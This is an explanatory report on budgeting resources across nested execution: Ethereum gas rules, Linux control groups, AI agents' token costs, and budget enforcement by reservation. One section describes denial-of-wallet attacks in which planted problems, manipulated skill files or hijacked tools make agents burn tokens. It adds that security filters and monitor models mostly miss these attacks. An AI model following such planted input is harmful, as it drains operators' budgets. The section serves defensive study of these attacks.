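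## How a budget passes through nested calls and subprocesses

An Ethereum contract can call other contracts, which can call more contracts. Each call opens a new call frame, and the EVM takes the frame's gas from the caller's gas.

### How much gas a caller can pass on

The caller names the amount of gas the callee may use. Until 2016 it could hand over everything it had left. EIP-150, the upgrade that also raised the prices of state reads, introduced a maximum. If the caller has g gas left after paying for the call itself, the callee can receive at most

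g − ⌊g/64⌋,

or about 63/64 of it. If the caller asks for more, the EVM passes on this maximum and the call goes ahead. The caller always keeps at least a 64th, so it can still do a little work if the callee uses up everything it received.

The deduction applies again at every level. After n nested calls, at most (63/64)ⁿ of the original gas is left, even before subtracting what the calls cost:

| Levels of calls | Gas left, at most |
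|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% |
| 44 | 50% |
| 100 | 21% |
| 340 | 0.5% |
| 1,024 | 0.00001% |

The EVM also has a fixed limit of 1,024 levels, but transactions run out of gas long before they reach it. EIP-150 put the practical maximum at about 340 levels, in a passage quoted in Bitslog's *The Dark Side of Ethereum 1/64th CALL Gas Reduction* (2020). The exact depth depends on the gas limit and the gas charged per call. Today a contract that keeps calling itself uses at least 100 gas each time, so a transaction with the highest permitted gas limit would reach about 500 levels.

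The rule requires senders to supply gas they won't use. A contract that does its work 44 levels down needs about twice as much gas at the start as the work consumes. The sender gets the rest back but must have the money for it upfront. The rule also makes it harder for wallets to choose a gas limit, because the gas a transaction used in a trial run may not be enough to run it again. Most nodes therefore search for the lowest sufficient limit by running the transaction repeatedly and halving the range each time, which could take 23 runs at the block limit of 2020. The Bitslog post presents a contract that kept this search running for 38 seconds on an ordinary PC.

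The writer helped design RSK, another blockchain that runs EVM contracts. RSK left out the 63/64 rule and capped call depth at 400 levels, so he is defending his own choice, but the arithmetic is right. He proposes instead holding back a 64th of the gas at every level until the whole transaction ends. The required limit would then be the gas used plus the gas held back, and a node could calculate it in one run.

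### When a callee returns, reverts or fails

Suppose a caller has 64,000 gas after paying for a call and passes on the maximum of 63,000. The callee uses 40,000 gas and then ends in one of three ways:

| How the callee ends | Its changes to the state | Gas it gives back | Gas the caller then has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns normally | Stay | 23,000 | 24,000 |
| Reverts | Undone | 23,000 | 24,000 |
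| Fails, for example on an invalid opcode | Undone | 0 | 1,000 |

When a call fails, the caller continues with whatever gas it has left. It receives a 1 if the call succeeded and a 0 if it failed. Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, checks this result automatically after an ordinary call and reverts the caller if the result is 0. Programmers who use low-level calls have to check the result themselves, and in Ethereum's early years they often forgot.

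### Inner calls that run short

A caller can keep running after its callee fails, so a transaction can succeed even though the part its user cared about failed. Some services let users sign an order that someone else, a relayer, submits and pays for. The relayer sends the order to a contract, which marks it as done and then makes the call the user asked for.

Suppose the user's call needs 300,000 gas, but the relayer sets the transaction's limit so low that only 203,174 gas remains when the contract makes the call. The callee gets 200,000 and runs out. The contract still has 3,174 gas, enough to finish if it has little left to do. If it ignores the failed result, the transaction succeeds, the order counts as done and nobody can submit it again. Specifying 300,000 gas for the callee doesn't prevent this, because the EVM passes on less.

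One remedy is to include the required gas in the signed order. Before making the inner call, the contract checks that it can pass on at least that much and reverts if it can't, which leaves the order open. This is more precise than reverting whenever the inner call fails, which would leave a relayer with no lasting record of having submitted an order that failed through the user's own fault.

An older version of this problem involved call depth instead of gas. Before EIP-150, an attacker could call a contract from just below level 1,024, so that the contract's own calls failed at once, however much gas it had. Bitslog mentions several successful attacks and a study that found about 1,500 deployed contracts at risk. The 63/64 rule ended these attacks because reaching such depths now takes too much gas. Contract programmers now have to watch only their gas.

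### Lookups that take longer in deeper calls

The rule also reduced the damage from an operation that took more work at greater call depth but had a fixed gas charge. Several Ethereum clients kept each call frame's unfinished changes in a separate cache so that they could discard the changes if the call failed. To look up an account balance 1,000 calls deep, such a client might have to search 1,000 caches before reading the stored state, because any of the frames could have changed the balance. Bitslog estimated that one cache search took 20 gas' worth of work. By that estimate, the lookup should have cost 20,000 gas, but it cost 20 before EIP-150 and 400 after it.

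An attacker with twice the gas could go twice as deep and make twice as many lookups there, so the total work could quadruple. Under the rules before EIP-150, a transaction with 8 million gas could reach the maximum depth using about 750,000 gas and use the rest on lookups, forcing more than 300 million cache searches. After EIP-150, the attacker's best option was about 7,000 lookups at level 66, which forced 462,000 searches, about 665 times fewer. The higher gas charge for a lookup accounts for a factor of 20, and the 63/64 rule accounts for the remaining factor of about 33. These figures are calculations, and nobody appears to have timed the attack itself.

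Under EIP-150, a lookup still has the same price at every call depth, but attackers have too little gas left to do much at the depths where that price is most wrong. Geth avoided the problem by writing each change directly into one shared copy of the state and keeping a list of the old values, so a lookup takes the same time at any depth. Undoing a failed call can take many steps, but Geth undoes each change at most once, and the program has already paid gas to make it.

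### A second allowance for new state

The Glamsterdam upgrade will meter new state separately from execution, but each transaction will still have a single gas limit, which the EVM will divide. Gas above 16,777,216 goes into a reservoir that can be used only for new state, and the rest is ordinary gas. A limit of 20 million, for example, puts 3,222,784 gas into the reservoir, enough to fill 32 storage slots at 97,920 gas each. Creating new state uses the reservoir first and then ordinary gas. A transaction with a limit of 16,777,216 or less starts with an empty reservoir, so it uses ordinary gas for everything.

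EIP-8037, by Silva and colleagues, passes the whole reservoir to the callee and applies the 63/64 rule only to ordinary gas. This is probably because the callee can't spend the reservoir on further calls or lookups, so holding part of it back wouldn't limit call depth. The caller gets back whatever the callee leaves, but it can't limit how much of the reservoir the callee uses. If the callee creates a lot of state, the caller may have to use ordinary gas to create its own.

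If the callee fails, the EVM discards its new state and therefore restores the reservoir to its level at the start of the call. Suppose a callee receives 200,000 ordinary gas and a reservoir of 50,000, and fills one slot. It takes 50,000 from the reservoir and the other 47,920 from ordinary gas. If it then reverts, the caller gets back the full reservoir, the 47,920 and any other ordinary gas the callee hadn't used. If it fails outright, the caller gets back the reservoir but none of the ordinary gas. The Ethereum Foundation's *Test State Gas CALL* describes tests for both outcomes, including failures several calls deep.

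Developers also had to decide which frame to charge when a call creates something new. Ethereum's *8037 Spec Breakout, Pt. 2 Notes* (2026) records what they decided at a meeting in April. They chose to charge the caller for a new account, because a callee that is only receiving ether may have only 2,300 gas, and creating an account will use 183,600. They chose to charge a new contract's own frame for storing its code, so that the frame's allowance limits the charge.

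Refunds across frames were the hardest part. If one call fills a slot and a later call in the same transaction empties it, the EVM must refund the 97,920 gas. But the EVM charged the earlier call's frame, so the frame that empties the slot has no record of whether the gas came from the reservoir or from ordinary gas.

Developers considered three solutions. Letting the gas disappear was simple but overcharged users. Always putting it into the reservoir was easy to program, but it turned ordinary gas into gas that could no longer be used for computation, and it gave users a reason to set needlessly high limits. Returning it to its source required more bookkeeping. A test network was due to start that night, so they temporarily put all refunds into the reservoir and kept working on the third solution.

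The final text returns the gas to its source. Each frame counts the ordinary gas it has spent on new state and not yet recovered. A refund first repays that amount, and any excess goes into the reservoir. When a callee succeeds, the EVM adds its count to the caller's and then moves gas from the reservoir to the caller's ordinary gas, up to

the smaller of the reservoir and the caller's count.

Suppose a contract starts with 1 million ordinary gas and an empty reservoir, and calls another contract twice. The first call fills a slot and the second empties it. Leaving out all other charges, the totals develop as follows:

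| Moment | Ordinary gas | Reservoir | Ordinary gas spent on state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first call | 902,080 | 0 | 97,920 |
| Second call empties the slot | 902,080 | 97,920 | 97,920 |
| Second call has returned | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

If the second call empties the slot and then fails, the slot is full again, so the refund must be cancelled. Restoring the reservoir to its level at the start of that call does this. Otherwise, the caller could receive gas for state that still exists.

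Under EIP-8037, a caller can have more ordinary gas after a call than before it, which can break contracts that measure gas use by subtraction, whether their own or a callee's. Silva and colleagues also warn about services that bundle several users' operations into one transaction. The users share one reservoir, which isn't included when a contract checks its remaining gas, so one user's refund can cover another's storage without appearing in either user's measured gas.

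### Limits on single processes

A similar problem arises in operating systems when one program starts others. On Linux, a process (a running program) creates a new one with a call named fork. An operator can limit a process to, say, 60 seconds of processor time and a gigabyte of address space. The new process inherits its parent's limits, according to the Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)*, but its count of processor time starts at zero, according to *fork(2)* in the same collection.

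Limiting the time each process can use doesn't limit the total. A program with a limit of 60 seconds can start 99 others with the same limit, and together they can use 6,000 seconds. The program can also keep running indefinitely if each process starts a successor just before its own time is up.

Linux has an older limit on the number of processes, but it counts all of a user's processes instead of those that one program started, so a runaway program can use up the allowance and prevent the same user's other programs from starting processes. Linux also doesn't enforce this limit on the administrator account or on processes with certain privileges.

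### Limits on a process and everything it starts

Control groups, another Linux feature, count the resources used by a process and its descendants together. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes a tree of groups in which every process belongs to exactly one group. A new process starts in its parent's group. A limit on a group covers all processes in it and in the groups below it, and a lower group can tighten the limit but not loosen it.

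An operator can also let a program divide its control group into smaller ones. If the operator sets the permissions correctly, the program can't change the limits on its own group or move its processes out of the group. The limits then cover everything the program starts, and the program can't tamper with them, so control groups can meet two of the tests for a metered system.

| Control | What it limits | What happens at the limit |
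|---|---|---|
| cpu.max | Processor time in each period, by default a tenth of a second | Processes wait for the next period |
| memory.high | Memory, as a soft limit | Linux slows the processes and tries to free memory |
| memory.max | Memory, as a hard limit | Linux kills a process if it can't free enough memory |
| pids.max | Number of processes and threads | Attempts to start more fail |

A fork bomb, a program that only starts copies of itself, shows why the number of processes needs its own limit. If the number doubles each round, there are more than a million copies after 20 rounds. Limits on each process don't help, since each copy does almost nothing. Even a memory limit on the group may come too late, because a fork bomb is likely to use up the available process numbers first, as Heo notes. With pids.max set to 100, the group can't grow beyond 100 processes by forking. The operator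 can then kill the whole group with one command, which also catches copies that are just starting.

The processor control limits the rate of use, not the total. A group limited to half a processor can use up to 12 hours of processor time a day for as long as it runs. Linux records the total for each group and its descendants, so an operator can enforce a fixed budget by writing a program that regularly reads this total and kills the group once it exceeds the budget. The group can still overshoot between readings.

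Passing on gas also reserves it for the called contract. Once a caller has passed on 50,000 gas, no other contract can spend it. A control group's memory limit doesn't reserve memory in this way, and the limits of the groups inside a parent group may add up to more than the parent's own limit. If a parent group limited to 4 gigabytes contains three groups limited to 2 gigabytes each, any two of them can use all 4 and leave none for the third. This arrangement uses memory more efficiently, since the groups rarely all need their maximum at once, but a process can be killed while its own group is well within its limit. Linux has a separate setting that protects a minimum amount of memory for a group.

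Heo describes Linux's memory tracking as "not completely water-tight". If processes in different groups use the same memory, Linux charges only one of the groups, and which one is unpredictable. If a process moves to another group, the memory it has already used stays charged to the old group.

### Work the system does on a program's behalf

Control groups follow the family tree of processes, but a task may involve unrelated processes, or just a small part of one process. *Resource containers* (Banga, Druschel and Mogul, 1999) examined this problem on web servers. A single server process might handle thousands of connections, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, did much of the work. When a network packet arrived, most systems charged the time spent on it to whichever process was running, or to nobody.

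"Resource Containers: A New Facility for Resource Management in Server Systems" proposes giving each activity, such as one visitor's connection, its own account, called a resource container. The server switches containers whenever it switches connections, and the kernel charges its network processing to the container the packet belongs to. If the server needs a separate program to generate a page, it passes the container to that program, even if the program was already running. Like control groups, containers form a tree in which a parent's limit covers its children.

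Banga and colleagues built this into Digital UNIX, a commercial operating system of the time. In one experiment, some requests each started a separate program that used about two seconds of processor time to generate a page. With four such requests at once, the unmodified server got only 40 percent of the processor, and its output of ordinary pages fell to 44 percent of the maximum. They then put all these programs under one container limited to 30 percent of the processor. The system enforced the limit almost exactly, and the output of ordinary pages barely changed as the number of these requests rose from one to five.

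A second experiment flooded the server with fake connection requests. The unmodified server stopped serving real visitors at about 10,000 fake requests a second. The modified server put requests from the attackers' addresses into a low-priority container and still delivered about 73 percent of its maximum throughput at 70,000 a second. It lost the other 27 percent because the kernel must do some work on each packet before it can tell which container to charge. The defense works only if attackers can't fake their addresses.

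The containers barely slowed the server, but the prototype assumed that programs would cooperate. A process could detach a container from its parent container, and Banga and colleagues left out the access rules that a practical version would need, which control groups have. But when a program asks a running database to do some work, Linux normally charges the processor time to the database's control group, whereas a resource container could be passed along with the request.

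### AI coding agents under control groups

An AI coding agent starts many short-lived processes, such as compilers and test programs, that use very different amounts of memory. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this across 144 runs of the coding agent Claude Code on real software problems from the SWE-rebench collection. The agent used the model Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet in 33 runs and GLM-4.7-Flash on the same machine in the other 111. The researchers gave each run its own container (an isolated software environment) without resource limits, and recorded memory and processor use every second.

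On average, the agents used only 13 percent of one processor core with Haiku and 8 percent with GLM. Memory was scarcer. The agent program held steady at about 185 megabytes, but tests and software installations pushed the total to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, usually for only a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory peaked at 4,060 megabytes, 15.4 times its average of 264. With Haiku, tool calls took up 28.5 percent of the time but contained 98.5 percent of the sharp rises in memory. The link was weaker with GLM, where tool calls took up 35.8 percent of the time and contained 67.3 percent of the rises.

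A single memory limit for the whole agent works poorly for this pattern. In the extreme run, a limit at the peak would have left more than 90 percent of the memory idle on average, while a limit near the average would have made Linux kill a process during a test. If that process is the agent itself, the agent can lose minutes of work, though it would lose less if it regularly saved its conversation to disk.

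Past runs are also an unreliable guide to the right limit. Peak memory ranged from 197 megabytes to 4 gigabytes across tasks. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent found a different solution each time. One task is too few to show how much runs vary in general. Agents also repeated the same test command at least three times in a row in 85 percent of the Haiku runs and 97 percent of the GLM runs, and some memory, up to 502 megabytes, stayed in use from one attempt to the next.

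The proposed AgentCgroup system gives each agent a control group and each shell command a temporary group inside it. A small program intercepts the command, creates its group, records the command's peak memory and duration, and removes the group afterward. Before running a command, the agent can announce whether the command will need a lot of memory or a little, and the system sets the command's soft limit accordingly. If a command exceeds its limit and Linux kills it, the agent receives a message with the amount of memory used and a suggestion to try something smaller, such as running fewer tests. The limit on the agent's whole group applies regardless of what the agent announces.

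When memory runs short, AgentCgroup first slows or freezes less important groups. It does this with small programs inside the kernel, because a burst of one or two seconds can end before an ordinary monitoring program reacts.

Zheng and colleagues tested this part by replaying the recorded memory use of three agents, one high-priority and two low-priority, at 50 times the original speed. Their peak memory use totaled about 1,233 megabytes. With 1,100 megabytes available, ordinary Linux killed one of the low-priority processes. With AgentCgroup, all three finished, and the high-priority one took only 2.8 percent longer. In a second test with 1,300 megabytes, 95 percent of the high-priority agent's memory requests completed within 50 milliseconds, down from 71.

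Three replayed recordings are weak evidence, and a recording can't respond to a message. The test therefore didn't show whether agents predict their memory needs well, or whether they choose smaller commands after a failure. The system also needed changes to Linux that kernel developers were still reviewing in early 2026.

Control groups can limit only resource use on the operator's machine. When the agent used Haiku, the model ran on the provider's computers, so the agent's control group counted the work of sending requests and reading replies but not the tokens the provider billed for.

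## What AI agents consume and how they overrun

An AI agent's operator depends on several suppliers, and each measures a different kind of usage. Ye and Tan list tokens, calls to outside services, rounds of the agent's loop, web searches, computing time and outside fees, and give each its own budget. For example, an operator might allow an agent 100,000 tokens, 50 calls and $5 in fees, and stop it when it reaches any of these limits.

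| Resource | Who measures it | When the operator learns the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output tokens | Model provider | With each reply |
| Hidden reasoning tokens | Model provider | With each reply, as a total only |
| Paid tools | The tool's seller | After each call or on the invoice |
| Machine time and memory | The operator's own system or a cloud company | While the agent runs |
| Storage | The same | Continuously, even after the agent has stopped |
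| Other people's free services | Their owners, if anyone | Often never |

Reasoning tokens are text that a model generates while working toward an answer. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) point out in *OverThink* that providers charge for this text but often hide it, so two identical answers can differ greatly in price and the customer can't see why. The last row of the table has no price. If an agent loads a free website a thousand times, the site's owner bears the cost.

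### Why long conversations cost so much

An agent usually sends the whole conversation again with every model call, so that the model has the earlier steps to work from. The provider charges for all of it each time. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total. If the first prompt has P tokens and each step adds T, then call number n sends P + (n − 1)T tokens. Over N calls, the input adds up to

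N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T.

Suppose the first prompt has 5,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. Twenty calls then use 100,000 + 380,000 = 480,000 input tokens, although the last call contains only 43,000. The table uses the price of $3 per million input tokens listed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*.

| Model calls | Tokens in the last call | Total input tokens | Cost of input |
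|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23,000 | 140,000 | $0.42 |
| 20 | 43,000 | 480,000 | $1.44 |
| 40 | 83,000 | 1,760,000 | $5.28 |
| 80 | 163,000 | 6,720,000 | $20.16 |

Going from 20 calls to 80 makes the input 14 times as expensive. Many providers discount text they have recently processed, which reduces the bill, but the bill still grows faster than the number of calls. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, the 20 calls cost as much as 86,700 full-price tokens and the 80 calls as much as 818,700, which is more than nine times as much.

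In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on real work. They ran a coding agent, OpenHands, with eight models on 500 software problems, four times each. The agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code. Input made up most of the cost, even with the discount for repeated text. By the formula, input grows quadratically if each step adds a similar amount, though the paper calls the growth exponential.

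An operator can slow this growth by shortening the history. In tests with two providers, Zhang and colleagues found that keeping the full text raised the average cost of a session by 21 to 36 percent. When old tool results were deleted, the agents completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on them, compared with 10 with one provider and 11 with the other when the results were compressed.

A limit on the number of steps only loosely limits cost. Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks and report that all of them let an operator cap the number of steps and offered at least partial token limits, but none let the operator set a budget in money.

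### Why the cost is hard to know in advance

A model provider publishes a price per token, but the cost of a reply, unlike the gas cost of an opcode, is not known until the model finishes it. The operator can cap the length of the reply. For reasoning models, Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, warns that this cap may not cover the hidden tokens and recommends the provider's separate reasoning controls as the main limit.

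The number of calls is uncertain too. When Bai and colleagues gave the same agent the same problem four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off, while the expensive runs more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Agents also used more tokens on problems that no model could solve than on problems that every model solved. The difference was about 2 million tokens for Kimi-K2 and less than half a million for GPT-5.

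Forecasts of token use were poor. Eleven percent of the tasks that human experts expected to take over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. The models' forecasts correlated with their actual use at 0.39 at best, and all the models underestimated. Newer models may do better. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap trial can help predict what a new coding task will cost, and that describing the task more carefully can reduce the cost substantially in some cases.

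Prices are also outside the operator's control. A model provider can change its prices, or the way it divides text into tokens, without the agreement that a new gas schedule requires. Khan notes that an operator's meter relies on the usage figures the provider reports, and that a reply canceled partway may arrive without a final count. The meter's total can therefore differ from the invoice even when its arithmetic is correct.

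### A catalog of overruns

In June 2026, Khan published a catalog of 63 confirmed incidents in which agents ran up unexpected costs, drawn from 21 open-source projects. Khan counted an incident as confirmed if a user had described the overrun in a public report on GitHub, where programmers share code and discuss bugs. Each entry quotes the report and gives the loss if the user stated one.

Khan started from agent projects with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks on GitHub) and kept those that offered a budget setting or had a report whose title mentioned runaway spending. He then searched the projects' reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". In the first round a language model screened about 950 candidates before he judged them, and in the second he searched by hand. He found 110 entries from 2023 to April 2026: the 63 incidents, 28 cases in which maintainers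 acknowledged a gap in their budget controls, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

Khan sorted all 110 entries into eight groups by cause:

| Cause | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 | 12 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No overall budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
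| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that inflate costs | 6 | 2 |

The counts include feature requests and acknowledged gaps, so they can't be used to work out how many of the 63 incidents had each cause. The classification by cause is also uncertain. When a second person classified the entries independently, agreement on cause was only 0.44 by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two raters agreed well on poor visibility of costs (0.78) and fairly well on media (0.65), but the other groups overlapped, and Khan calls the whole classification exploratory.

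Agreement on the type of case was much better, at 0.837. But the raters used different categories from the split given above. By their labels, the final catalog has 27 fixed bugs, 55 unfixed bugs, 7 statements by maintainers and 21 feature requests, so the high agreement supports the figure of 63 only indirectly. Khan advises caution with that figure because unfixed bugs and feature requests were the hardest to tell apart.

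The largest documented loss was about $2,150, reported by a single user. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, which got stuck repeatedly compressing its own conversation. In a third project, an extra model observing the agent's work consumed up to 2 million tokens in one call. Developers often fixed such faults within a day or two of a report. Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented the overrun before a user paid, but the collection consists of reported overruns, so it would almost never include such a case.

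The catalog shows that the same kinds of failure recur in projects that different people built. It can't show how often they happen, because Khan chose projects partly for having such problems and nobody knows how many agent runs ended without trouble. Entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but far more people were using agents by then. The LangChain family of projects accounts for 33 entries, which may only mean that its users file many reports.

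Khan tested the effect of his selection by choosing 20 popular agent projects without regard to budget problems and reading 186 of their 3,461 reports. He found likely overruns or related gaps in 12 of the 20 projects, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes from the search terms alone. However, only one person judged the reports, mostly from the title and first comment. The 12 in 20 is also a share of projects, so it doesn't measure how often individual runs overrun.

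### The $47,000 bill

Articles about AI agents often repeat a story in which four agents were researching market data and two of them kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, resulting in a $47,000 invoice. Ye and Tan open their paper with this story as fact and cite only a November 2025 article on the site Tech Startups. Anhaia traces the story to an earlier post on Medium, where anyone can publish. He notes that the later article gave the agents roles, such as analysis and verification, that the post had not mentioned.

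ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the original account to GetOnStack, a company developing a platform to prevent this kind of failure, and warns that the account is promotional. A condensed repost by Data Party THU, *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, likewise ends by arguing that multi-agent systems need dedicated infrastructure. All these versions appear to come from one company's description of its own loss, and none reproduces an invoice or a log.

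The weekly costs in the story also don't add up to the reported total. They are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which sum to $25,658. The other $21,342 is unexplained in the retellings.

A bill of this size is possible. At $3 per million input tokens, $18,400 buys about 6.1 billion tokens. Two agents sending 100,000 tokens with each call would use that many in a week if they made one call every ten seconds between them. But the story is an anecdote from a company with something to sell. Khan's $2,150 case also depends on a user's statement, but that user was reporting a fault in public to the people who could check it.

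### Outsiders who make an agent spend

The overruns described so far were accidental. But an agent reads web pages, files and tool results that other people control, and some of them may want to run up its bill. Researchers call doing this deliberately a denial-of-wallet attack. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software security risks, covers the wider problem as Unbounded Consumption, entry LLM10 in its 2025 list for language models. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites this entry as the category for its own attack.

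Kumar and colleagues placed distracting problems in material that a model had to read to answer a question. The model worked on them in its hidden reasoning and usually still answered the user as well as before. Across nine models, the largest increase was in OpenAI's o1, which went from 160 reasoning tokens to 7,440, or 46 times as many. On another set of questions, the attack also added roughly 7,000 tokens, but o1 started from 570, so its total of 7,150 was only 13 times as many. The added cost per question is small. GPT-5 used about 3,050 extra tokens on that second set, which cost 3 cents at $10 per million. The harm comes from the cost adding up over many questions, particularly for a company that offers its service free or at a flat rate and pays for the tokens itself.

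Kumar and colleagues also tested three coding agents. The table gives average token counts with and without a manipulated skill file, a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task:

| Agent and model | Reasoning, normal | Reasoning, attacked | Output, normal | Output, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 | 795 | 2,657 | 9,929 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 | 622 | 2,495 | 10,545 |
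| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 | 9,175 | 182 | 389 |

Every agent still produced code that passed its tests. Kumar and colleagues consider Claude Code the most robust of the three because its reasoning grew least, but its output, which the operator also pays for, more than quadrupled. Newer models were no more resistant. Under attack, Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 1,710.

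A cap on the length of each reply limits the damage from a single model call, but an agent makes many calls. Zhou and colleagues changed tools so that agents kept calling them with long requests before receiving the correct result. They tested six models on 464 queries in a simulator. In one set of tasks, Mistral Large's output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255, a factor of 658. The smallest increase was a factor of 65, for Seed-32B. Agents still completed between 76 and 96 percent of the tasks. The attack also cut the speed of a normal task running on the same machines by about half.

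These factors are so large partly because the normal tasks were tiny, each needing just one tool. Measurements closer to real use are lower. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Clawdrain* (2026) found that a malicious skill made the agent OpenClaw use six to seven times as many tokens on a live service, and sometimes about nine times as many when the attack went wrong. *OverServe* (2026) gives an example in which a tool reported truthfully on a background process and the agent made 42 calls, 38 of them to check the status, an 8.4-fold amplification.

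Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker takes over a tool that the operator has already approved. Over 243 runs with six model families, total input reached up to 14,293 times the input of the first call. This ratio overstates the damage because input also accumulates in normal sessions. The 80-call conversation in the earlier table would have a ratio of 1,344 without any attacker. Their cost comparison is more informative. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive normal one.

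### How well defenses work

Security filters mostly miss these attacks because neither the tool's text nor the final answer looks harmful. Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial and open-source filters, and none flagged their attacks. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, models that reviewed the agent's whole run for unsafe behavior flagged fewer than 3 percent of attacks.

Changing the untrusted text before the model reads it works better but can remove information the model needs. Kumar and colleagues had another model paraphrase the text. Without any defense, a generic attack caused a sixfold increase in reasoning. With paraphrasing, reasoning fell to half its normal amount under the generic attack and was 1.5 times the normal amount under an attack written for the particular text. Accuracy was 50 and 40 percent respectively, down from 60 percent in normal use. Kumar and colleagues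 describe the defenses as largely ineffective, which seems too harsh for paraphrasing.

Caps on tokens and tool calls limited the loss in Zhou and colleagues' tests, but the attack still used as much of the allowance as it could. An operator who sets a generous cap for difficult tasks therefore gives an attacker the same amount to waste on easy ones. A cap on each session also does not limit the total if the attacker can affect many sessions, so the operator needs a limit across all of them, like Ethereum's cap on each block.

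Zhang and colleagues put the checks in the program that runs the agent, which applies them before each new model call. The checks limit prompt size, conversation growth, the number of further calls and the total spent. They stopped all 41 recorded attacks under each of three settings, though recorded attacks can't adapt to a defense. In a live test, they blocked all 10 attacks and let all 20 normal tasks finish. The normal tasks had only four steps, so the test doesn't show how often the limits would interrupt long, legitimate work.

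Few tools come with such protection. Zhang and colleagues examined 95 randomly chosen public projects that connect tools to agents, and found that 17 had a working safeguard of any of the four kinds. Only one project limited cost. However, a tool's author can't see an agent's total spending, so the agent's operator has to limit it.

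## How to enforce one budget across agents that delegate

An operator who checks an agent's spending after each model call can stop the next call, but not the one that went over budget. To prevent any call from going over budget, the operator's program has to reserve the most that call could cost before sending it, much as an Ethereum node deducts the full gas limit before running any code. If several agents share a budget, the program must also keep them from reserving the same money twice.

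### Reserve, run, settle

Leaving hidden reasoning tokens aside for now, the most a model call can cost is

reservation = input tokens × input price + output cap × output price.

The output cap is the longest reply the request allows, and the provider's servers enforce it. If the reservation exceeds the remaining budget, the program refuses the call. Otherwise it deducts the reservation, sends the call and afterward returns any unspent part to the budget.

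Take illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A call with 20,000 input tokens and an output cap of 4,000 reserves $0.06 + $0.06 = $0.12. If the reply has only 1,000 tokens, the output costs $0.015 and the whole call $0.075, so $0.045 goes back. With a budget of $0.30, three such calls in a row look like this:

| Moment | Reserved | Spent | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
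| Start | $0 | $0 | $0.300 |
| First call sent | $0.120 | $0 | $0.180 |
| First call settled | $0 | $0.075 | $0.225 |
| Second call sent | $0.120 | $0.075 | $0.105 |
| Second call settled | $0 | $0.150 | $0.150 |
| Third call sent | $0.120 | $0.150 | $0.030 |
| Third call settled | $0 | $0.225 | $0.075 |

The program refuses a fourth call because the remaining $0.075 doesn't cover the reservation, even though each earlier call cost that much. It could instead make the call fit by lowering the output cap to 1,000 tokens, but that might cut the reply short.

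Khan compared this method with five common tools for limiting an agent, using an agent stuck in a loop of retries with a budget of $0.02. Three of the tools limited the number of steps or turns, and the other two tracked money but checked it only after each call. All five went over budget in all 30 runs, while Khan's software, which reserves first, never did. He had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible, so the 30 runs were close to one run repeated. His software also stayed within budget in a further 160 runs, most of them with more variation.

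### How much to set aside

The operator's program usually has to estimate the number of input tokens because the provider counts them. Khan's software uses the length of the text in bytes as a cautious estimate and adds a safety margin for Anthropic's models. Over 5,190 calls, the average reservation was 6.2 times the actual cost, and the median was 2.5 times. Using the model's own method of counting tokens reduced reservations to about 1.0 to 1.1 times the cost but added roughly 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

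Oversized reservations lead the program to refuse work it could have paid for. Khan connected his software to Rig, an agent framework, and gave an agent 40 small tasks and a budget of $0.05. The software allowed 22 calls, which cost $0.0404 in total, and refused the other 18 because the remaining $0.0096 was less than the $0.0104 it reserved for each call. That reservation was 5.64 times the average cost of a call, about $0.0018. More work is refused when many agents run at once, since every call in progress ties up its full reservation. With $1 and the illustrative prices above, a program can have eight calls in progress at a time, although the money would pay for thirteen.

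A reservation that is too small is worse, because spending can then exceed the budget. This can happen with reasoning models. Khan puts their hidden tokens at 5 to 50 times the visible reply, so he excludes them from his guarantee. If the $0.075 call above also used 10,000 hidden tokens, it would cost $0.225, almost twice its reservation. If the provider offers a separate limit on reasoning, the program can add that limit to the reservation.

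Khan also simulated settlement with a provider that reports too little usage, running 1,000 sessions for each case:

| Share of the true cost the provider reports | Sessions over budget | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0% |
| Half | 666 | 13.9% |
| A fifth | 1,000 | 137.9% |
| A tenth | 1,000 | 354.4% |

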